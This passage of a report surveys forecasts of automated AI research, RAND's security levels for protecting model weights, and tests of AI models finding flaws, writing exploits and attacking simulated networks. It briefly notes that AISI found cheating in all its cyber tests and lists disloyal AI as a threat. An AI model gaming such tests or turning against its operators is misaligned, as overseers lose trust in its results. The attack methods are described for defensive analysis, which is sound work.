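| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The uplift in research labour that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests, because several of them use figures from Anthropic or its staff. The February date is based on METR's speed-up figure for Anthropic, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Discarding the histories that don't fit also has a problem. If an event occurs that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the world may be on one of the model's extreme paths, or the model may be wrong, in which case its extreme paths are no guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

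All the group's forecasts since August assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they estimate when a milestone will become technically feasible. A forecast that allows for regulation or pauses should give a later date, even if its writer accepts the group's model.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Kwa built an eight-parameter alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, because that model was hard to understand and its results depended too much on horizons. Changing only its setting for whether horizon doublings get harder or easier could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought horizons were too poorly defined to determine that setting, so the alternative leaves them out.

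The simpler model has two equations:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*f* = σ(*v*(log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*))

In the upper equation, *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *S*′ is the rate at which it rises. *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power contribute, and *β* sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so *L* is divided by 1 − *f*. With half the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and with 99% automated it gets a hundred times as many.

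In the lower equation, *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how readily better models turn into more automation.

Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate held, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years at the fast end of Kwa's range for *v* and 7.5 years at the slow end. That difference of almost five years comes from *v*, which nobody has measured well. Repeated trials of how much AI speeds up researchers could narrow the range.

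In Kwa's model, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Kwa chose three cautious assumptions: growth in capability doesn't speed up by itself, AI never takes over the last fraction of the work, and extra automated work can't make up for a shortage of human work. Even so, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of the simulations. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Kwa's model would give a later date only if automation were slow and software improvements also quickly became harder to make.

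"Any reasonable model" is a strong claim to base on a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa also says that testing it on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The model does show that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require the AI Futures Project's more dramatic assumptions. In that group's model, automation follows a curve that levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually does all the coding. Kwa finds the number somewhat arbitrary. The group replies that a curve levelling off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding that people do better, which it considers unrealistic.

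METR's November estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. In the model, automation multiplies the pace of software progress by (1 / (1 − *f*))^*α*, and the highest *α* that Kwa allowed was 0.35. At that value, a speed-up of 1.7 requires AI to be doing at least 78% of research tasks, and Kwa put the January share at 25–50%. The model reaches 78% within ten months only if nearly every relevant parameter is at its most aggressive value. With the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa later borrowed from Greenblatt, a share of 62% would produce the same speed-up. So either automation moved very fast in 2026, or research labour matters more than Kwa assumed in February, or METR's estimate is too high. Either of the first two would make the forecast date earlier than 2032.

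### What people forecast in 2026

Most people who give dates don't rely on a model of this kind, and they often forecast different things. Legg's figure below comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and Hassabis's from Kanchwala. Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), and the researcher Ege Erdil gave two forecasts in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

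| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI, able to do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
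| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Legg and Erdil could both be right if AI can do what a typical person can by 2028 and full automation follows twelve years later. But Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any expert before 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of something similar before 2028.

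There may also be a delay between AI becoming able to do a job and taking it over. One forecast discussed on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In its central scenario, AI would be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. Someone could accept that 25% chance and still expect little change in employment for most of a decade.

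Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the shorter forecast was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence about work that a program can check. AI research includes a lot of such work, so the evidence supports Patel's forecast for AI researchers better than the one for experts in every field. Good lawyers and managers depend more on the kinds of judgment that agents still lack.

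Redwood Research doubled its estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to about 30%, after seeing agents complete very large software tasks. It still considers this outcome less likely than not, and describes its guesses as fairly unstable.

Large groups of experts have generally been more cautious than the individuals in the table. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof. The forecasting panel LEAP includes experts,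 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and members of the public. On the questions whose answers are now known, most of them also expected progress to be slower than it was.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions of widespread automation have a poor record. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later.

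Recent forecasts of test results have mostly erred the other way. Todd compares forecasts made over the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
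| METR's 80% horizon (most of the LEAP panel) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help (most of the panel) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule is that whatever company leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen months.

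Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to nearly 20%. Part of the error in forecasting these scores came from treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, so a forecaster might have expected a score of 10% to rise only to 12%. Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

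Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but in March called that much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Astra's result in November was about 40 hours, on a different suite. Mechanically applying a four-month doubling time to the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 gives about 45 hours at the end of 2026, which so far is closer to Astra's result than either of Cotra's forecasts.

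In 2025, by contrast, AI had improved more slowly than forecast. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best system got 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the best score was 81%. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was about two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, then had to revise toward faster progress in 2026.

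The scoring of *AI 2027* has been just as unsteady. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that measures such as data-centre construction were raising the average. The group replied that revenue, which was at 80% of the prediction when it did the scoring, had since passed it. By August it put the overall pace at 70–90%. In November it judged AI's acceleration of research, which it had scored at 17% in February, to be five months ahead of the scenario. Research at Anthropic may well have sped up a great deal in those nine months, but so large a change probably also reflects the group's switch from its own estimates to METR's.

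It is only partly true that forecasters underestimate progress on tests and overestimate its effects on the world. Mathematics scores far exceeded expectations, but SWE-bench scores fell short of them. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP yet, while revenue exceeded forecasts.

Forecasters tend to respond to the last few months of progress. They expected too much in early 2025, when reasoning models were new. After progress that year was less dramatic than some had hoped, their forecasts for 2026 were too low, and they raised them sharply once agents improved. The AI Futures Project published its short timelines in November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic and during a run of famous proofs. If this habit persists, those timelines may prove somewhat too short. That prediction deserves little confidence, because nearly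 all of the scored forecasts cover the same two years. A single unexpected improvement in AI's programming and mathematics can make twenty forecasts wrong at once, which is much weaker evidence about forecasters than twenty separate mistakes would be.

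## Why security professionals prepare for abilities that do not exist yet

Security planners prepare for attacks that may never come because being unprepared usually does far more harm than preparing unnecessarily. If human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2029, a forecaster trying to predict the most likely outcome should bet against it, but a company may still have good reason to start work on a defence that takes three years to build.

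Planning starts with a threat model, which Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes as an account of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. A hospital might decide that its main threat is criminals who want a ransom for patient records, and who can write convincing emails but won't break into the building. It would then spend money on backups and email filters before guards.

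Attackers choose where to attack, so the weakest point matters most. Suppose there are nine ways into a system, eight with a 1% chance of success and one with a 50% chance. An attacker who knows the odds will pick the ninth, so the defender gains nothing by making the other eight twice as hard.

Planners also tend to give more weight to what an opponent could do than to what they expect it to want, because intentions can change in weeks, while secure buildings and new kinds of chips take years to build. A foreign intelligence service with little interest in a company's model today may want it badly once the model can do AI research.

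### Who makes the case, and what it consists of

Several people who apply this reasoning to AGI work at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation with close ties to the US national security community. Sella Nevo directs its centre on AI, security and technology, and Jim Mitre heads its division for global and emerging risks. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning models, moved from Google to Anthropic in 2025.

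The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) credits contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. These contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

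Put together, their case for preparing now has five premises:

1. Systems with human-level general competence, or something close to it, may arrive within the time that defences take to build.
2. Attackers would gain greatly from using or stealing such systems.
3. Present computer systems would not withstand attackers who had them.
4. The harm could be very large even if the systems fall short of full generality.
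5. Nobody can assume that the systems themselves will be loyal to their operators.

The conclusion doesn't depend on every premise. For example, a perfectly loyal system would still be worth stealing. But without the premise about timing, everyone could wait for the abilities to appear before preparing, and without the premise about attackers' gains, there would be much less to defend against.

### RAND's study of model weights

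*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is the most influential work on defending AI models. It examines how someone might copy a model's weights and what it would take to stop them. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it lists 38 attack methods in nine categories and rates how feasible each is for five classes of attacker.

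Some of the methods are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's products, and armed break-ins. RAND (2024) found real cases of most of these methods. An ordinary-looking USB cable, on sale for $180, gives an attacker remote control of any computer someone plugs it into.

Nevo explains two of the less obvious attack methods in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A side-channel attack uses the physical traces of a computation. One common kind of encryption repeatedly squares and multiplies numbers, and the two operations use different amounts of electricity, so an attacker who can measure the power supply can work out the secret key. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the target through a supplier. For example, hackers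 whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a back door into updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates, and the hackers broke further into more than 200 of those organisations. The hackers went unnoticed for about 14 months.

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

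| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights kept on servers only, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
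| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Insiders are a large part of the problem. Nevo asks the head of an AI company to imagine 50 employees, each with a 98% chance of never leaking the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With ten such employees, it is about 82%. For this reason, RAND advises cutting the number of people who can read the weights, but the experts disagreed on how far to go. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

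Limits on data transfer protect the weights even from someone who has already broken in. A large model's weights take up terabytes. If a hardware device lets only 100 kilobytes a second leave the network, copying two terabytes would take about 230 days, which gives the defenders a long time to notice. Some of the experts considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and get in the way of legitimate work.

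RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about higher levels. On the highest levels, some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Whether defences would be ready in time

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year. These included keeping fewer copies of the model weights and hiring skilled outsiders to try to steal them. Defenses against the most capable states might take far longer, for example five years. RAND said that security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist.

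Many leading AI companies now use the standard that came out of this work, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). However, *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies have only reached about SL3, so they should be able to stop criminals but not states. It also reports that an unauthorised group got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off the access, but the incident shows that a contractor can be the weak point in an otherwise careful company.

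Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026. It concentrates on the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings and changes to chips. Current AI chips lack some of the protection it calls for. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer around them to keep their memory private, and the threat models behind commercial chips leave out physical attacks. Companies may not be able to solve two other problems alone. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned, and private employers may not be able to vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

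Whether an early start matters depends on when the models arrive. Suppose full protection takes five years and a company can begin either now (the end of 2026) or three years later.

| Models worth a top-priority attack arrive | Years exposed if work starts now | Years exposed if work starts three years later |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 3 | 6 |
| End of 2033 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 2040 | 0 | 0 |

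Starting to prepare now makes a difference if the models arrive by 2034. Even Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The premise is only that the systems *may* arrive in time to matter, and almost every forecaster accepts that.

A five-year construction project is of limited use to forecasters who expect AGI in 2028, because three years is plenty of time for a theft. They should care most about the security measures companies can finish within a year.

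The five-year figure is much less certain than the premise. Nevo and colleagues gave it as an example and did not calculate it. The SL5 Task Force hopes to finish three or four years after its founding in March 2025. AI may speed up the software work, but it can do less to speed up constructing a building or getting a chip company to change its next design.

### What attackers would gain

A stolen model is valuable because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. Nevo cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. In 2024, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Thieves with their own copy also escape the developer's monitoring, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

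In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to seek economic and military advantage from AI, and terrorists to seek help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was already worried about this kind of misuse in 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), a summary of testimony to the US Senate, such weapons would most likely be developed using a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

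One objection is that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Nevo replies that this matters in a race between countries, but not if the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible. A model that can help make a weapon can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

Open models are a stronger reason for doubt. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, whose weights are public, are six months to a year behind the leaders. A criminal group willing to wait that long could download a comparable model for free. A state that stole a leading model would gain its abilities only six to twelve months sooner than it could have anyway. At METR's latest doubling time, that is the difference between an agent with a 40-hour time horizon and one with a horizon of 4 to 13 hours. Protecting weights therefore mostly delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends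 on how defenders use it.

Stealing AI models would become more valuable if companies kept their best ones to themselves, because a foreign rival couldn't wait for the public version. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to do this as AI takes over more AI research, because a company may then earn more by using a model to improve its successor than by using it to serve customers.

Stolen weights are also of limited use without chips. A small group might run a few copies of a model, while a state with large data centres could run millions. Such states therefore have the most to gain from theft, and they are also the hardest attackers to keep out. A state that can't use the model itself may still attack to stop a rival from having it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten sabotage, from hacking to physical attacks on data centres.

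Stealing ideas may be easier than stealing weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better. A person could pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, which a limit on data transfer would not prevent. A rival with enough chips and the right techniques could train its own model.

The premise about attackers' gains is therefore convincing for states and for models well ahead of anything public. It is weaker for criminals, who can already do a lot with what they can download.

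### Mitre's five problems

In March 2025, Mitre asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, listed what could go wrong:

- A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break through an enemy's computer defences in a single first strike.
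- AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, for example by making it easier to find hidden forces or by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
- It might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts how to make dangerous weapons.
- It might become an actor in its own right, with goals that its operators didn't choose.
- The race to build it might cause a conflict, even if nobody ever succeeds.

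These problems require very different levels of AI ability. A malicious mentor only has to explain one subject well, which a system could do even if it were very bad at ordinary office work. Instability requires no ability at all, because it can arise when governments believe a rival is close. A wonder weapon requires the most ability, because it has to work suddenly and against many defences at once.

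Mitre didn't say how likely any of these were, so the testimony can't show how much to spend preparing for them. Its recommendations were modest. Mitre said the government should understand the technology, experiment with military uses, and have plans ready for contingencies such as losing control of a system or being overtaken by China. Writing a plan costs very little compared with building an SL5 data centre, so even a sceptic could support it.

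### Carlini's case

In 2019, OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the dangers of GPT-2, its new language model. Carlini went as Google's representative to argue that the caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls that this argument was correct about GPT-2, which harmed nobody, but "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried were thinking about its successors.

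Carlini now places AI risks on a spectrum according to how capable a system must be to cause them. Fraudulent emails are near the low end. A convincing one takes a person hours of research into the victim, so criminals save that effort for valuable targets. A model can do this research for everyone without exceptional intelligence. Mass surveillance would take somewhat better models, and mass unemployment much better ones. Human extinction is at the far end. Carlini thinks the other harms are more likely than extinction and will come first, so someone can take future risks seriously without expecting extinction.

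Carlini asks sceptics to agree that if models do become highly capable, society should be willing to put controls on them. People who think models will never become that capable lose nothing by agreeing, just as someone who is certain that the Earth is round can safely promise to take action if it turns out to be flat.

The conditional is easy to accept because it requires no action until the condition comes true. But if a defence takes five years to develop, waiting for proof that models are dangerous means going without it for up to five years. To justify spending now, one also has to estimate how likely the condition is, which is what sceptics dispute. Carlini admits that if AI went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, the smaller harms would give no useful warning of the larger ones.

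### When early spending is worth it

Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify any amount of spending, because almost anything is possible. The way to answer them is to put numbers on the decision. Let *p* be the chance that models worth a top-priority attack arrive while an early start would still matter, *r* the amount by which the defences reduce the chance of a successful theft, *L* the loss from a theft, and *C* the cost. Spending early is worthwhile if

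*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that the defences cost $20 billion and would cut the chance of a theft from 40% to 20%, and that a theft would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected saving is then *p* × $200 billion, so the spending breaks even when *p* is 10%. These numbers are invented, though Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

Two changes make the case for acting early much stronger. Some of the spending may be useful whatever happens, for instance by also keeping out ordinary criminals. A government could also spend a little now on the slowest parts and delay the rest until the danger is clearer. The table shows the expected gain or loss in billions of dollars.

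| Chance that the models arrive (*p*) | Spend $20 billion now | The same, with $12 billion of benefits in any case | Spend $2 billion now and $18 billion only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −16 | −4 | +1.6 |
| 10% | 0 | +12 | +16.2 |
| 30% | +40 | +52 | +52.6 |

If the spending brings benefits whether or not the abilities arrive, the break-even probability falls from 10% to 4%. If most of the spending can wait, it falls to about 1%. Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both argue for delaying part of the work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes developing the tools without necessarily deploying them, and the Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This approach fails if the warning comes too late, or if the remaining work takes three years instead of six months.

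The critics are right that the formula is open to abuse. Someone who raises the loss a thousandfold, to many times the world's annual output, can justify the same $20 billion with a probability of one in ten thousand. A conclusion that depends on a tiny probability and an enormous loss deserves little trust, because nobody can estimate either one. But the probabilities in this debate aren't tiny. Even a reader who rejects the shortest forecasts can easily arrive at 10% or 20%.

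How well the defences work is a bigger uncertainty, and RAND's experts disagreed about it. If the defences cut the chance of theft by only two percentage points, the spending would barely break even, even if the models were certain to arrive. The levels above SL3 add nothing if SL3 already stops every attacker or if no defence can stop a determined state, so the case for SL5 holds only if neither is true.

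### Testing, diversion and self-interest

The objection that nobody can test a threat model for a system nobody can define is mostly mistaken in the case of theft, because the attackers are people. Thiergart and colleagues describe them quite precisely, as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and methods well ahead of public knowledge. Nevo has proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of AGI, in which US intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every three months, using their own secret techniques, to see whether the defences hold.

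The objection is much stronger for disloyal systems, where the attacker is the undefined system. The SL5 draft lists them as a threat but contains no measures specifically against them. As for states, RAND says most of their best operations never become public, so the known cases understate the danger. That is probably true, but it also means an absence of known attacks can never count against the threat model.

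The complaint that preparation diverts money from known weaknesses to imagined ones applies to some preparations more than others. RAND's urgent recommendations, such as better monitoring and programmes against insider threats, address known weaknesses, and RAND generally advises companies to get one security level working well before paying for the next. Rescorla has many of the same worries based on present systems alone, and thinks attackers currently have the advantage. Specially shielded buildings and isolated networks are harder to justify on these grounds because they would do little for an ordinary company's security. RAND also acknowledges that the higher security levels reduce productivity considerably.

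*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which security measures were most important and which were most cost-effective. They ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the most important. The three most cost-effective measures were a shared library of security resources, standards for test attacks, and plans for responding to incidents, but none of these was among the ten most important. A planner with little money should probably start with these three, which are also useful against present attackers.

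Self-interest is a fair concern, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and security firms sell more when customers are afraid. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Irregular, a firm that tests AI companies' security and could profit from the paper's advice. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, which urged companies to hire outside experts for this kind of testing. For the 2026 paper, RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

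Nevo thinks commercial incentives mainly push companies to spend too little on security. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and it falls behind if it pays for security and its rivals don't. In 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for comparable models. This record fits the sceptics' view just as well, since a company that only wanted to sound powerful would also talk about danger and spend little on preventing it.

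Interests like these are a reason to check the claims against evidence from people who don't profit from them. They affect some premises more than others. Nobody needs to trust an AI company to believe that states steal valuable technology, or that a secure data centre takes years to build. But AI companies hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their unreleased models are.

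## What computer attacks involving AI have shown

The case for preparing now assumes that present computer systems would not withstand attackers with highly capable AI. The evidence concerns three achievements that are often confused. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in software that an attacker could potentially use. Building a working attack, or exploit, means getting past the software's other protections and making the computer do something its owner doesn't want. Running a campaign means choosing a target, getting in, moving from machine to machine and taking something valuable before anyone intervenes. By late 2026, AI was extremely good at finding flaws and improving quickly at exploiting them, but few tests had included defenders who fought back.

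### Finding flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest, which would have let an attacker crash machines remotely, had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

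The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws. It could describe very few of them, because over 99% still had no fix. Outside experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. Anthropic sends the most severe findings to its checkers first, so agreement might be lower for the rest.

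Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence because it had to fix the flaws. One Firefox release in April fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* lists 423 security fixes for the month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

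Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws Mozilla had seen. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* adds that some of the flaws would be useful only to someone who had already broken through another layer of the browser. The count of 271 therefore overstates the number of ways to take over a computer. Still, an attacker needs only a few good flaws, and no human team had been finding them at close to this rate.

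The effect spread beyond one browser. By September, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mantell and Stewart also reported that the number of flaws disclosed by software makers and researchers jumped after Mythos Preview appeared.

### From a flaw to a working attack

In March, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' programs, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help. If that is right, any developer that builds a better general agent will probably also build a better attacker. *Measuring LLMs' ability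 to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine partial successes into a complete attack.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures this skill on 41 known flaws in the equivalent part of Google Chrome. It divides the route from flaw to full control into 16 stages. In *ExploitBench* (2026), published in May, GPT-5.5 gained full control with only one of the flaws, and an unreleased research model did so with 18. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.

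Astra may have come across some of these flaws in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5% on a second test, which used 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. The drop from 100% doesn't measure memorisation alone, because the newer flaws may be harder and the scores may count different things. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of full control. Astra scored about a quarter higher than Sol on the old flaws but seven times as high on the new ones, so the original benchmark had become too easy to show most of the difference between the models.

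Irregular, a security-testing firm, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that Astra solved 86 of them, while Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest group, called Elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings Irregular set in advance were an imperfect guide to what is difficult for AI.

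Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all their extra protections in place. But experts working with OpenAI report that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, took full control of a hardened operating system. Partly for this reason, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. The results may differ because specialists guided OpenAI's assessment, or because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Both assessments used Astra without the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work.

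Newer models have gone further. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber built 948 working exploits for Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Each exploit gave an attacker who already had some access to a machine more control over it. Attackers still have to get that initial access, which is one reason why having many exploits is not the same as carrying out an attack campaign.

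### Running a whole campaign

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The same version also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, the strongest US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

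AISI also estimates time horizons for shorter security tasks. In February, it found that the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks, even with a tight limit on computing, that AISI couldn't tell at what task length their success rate would begin to fall.

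The ranges are easier to attack than a real company. The agent starts with access to the network, the designers have made sure a route to the goal exists, nobody is defending the machines, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI has also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, which makes the scores harder to trust.

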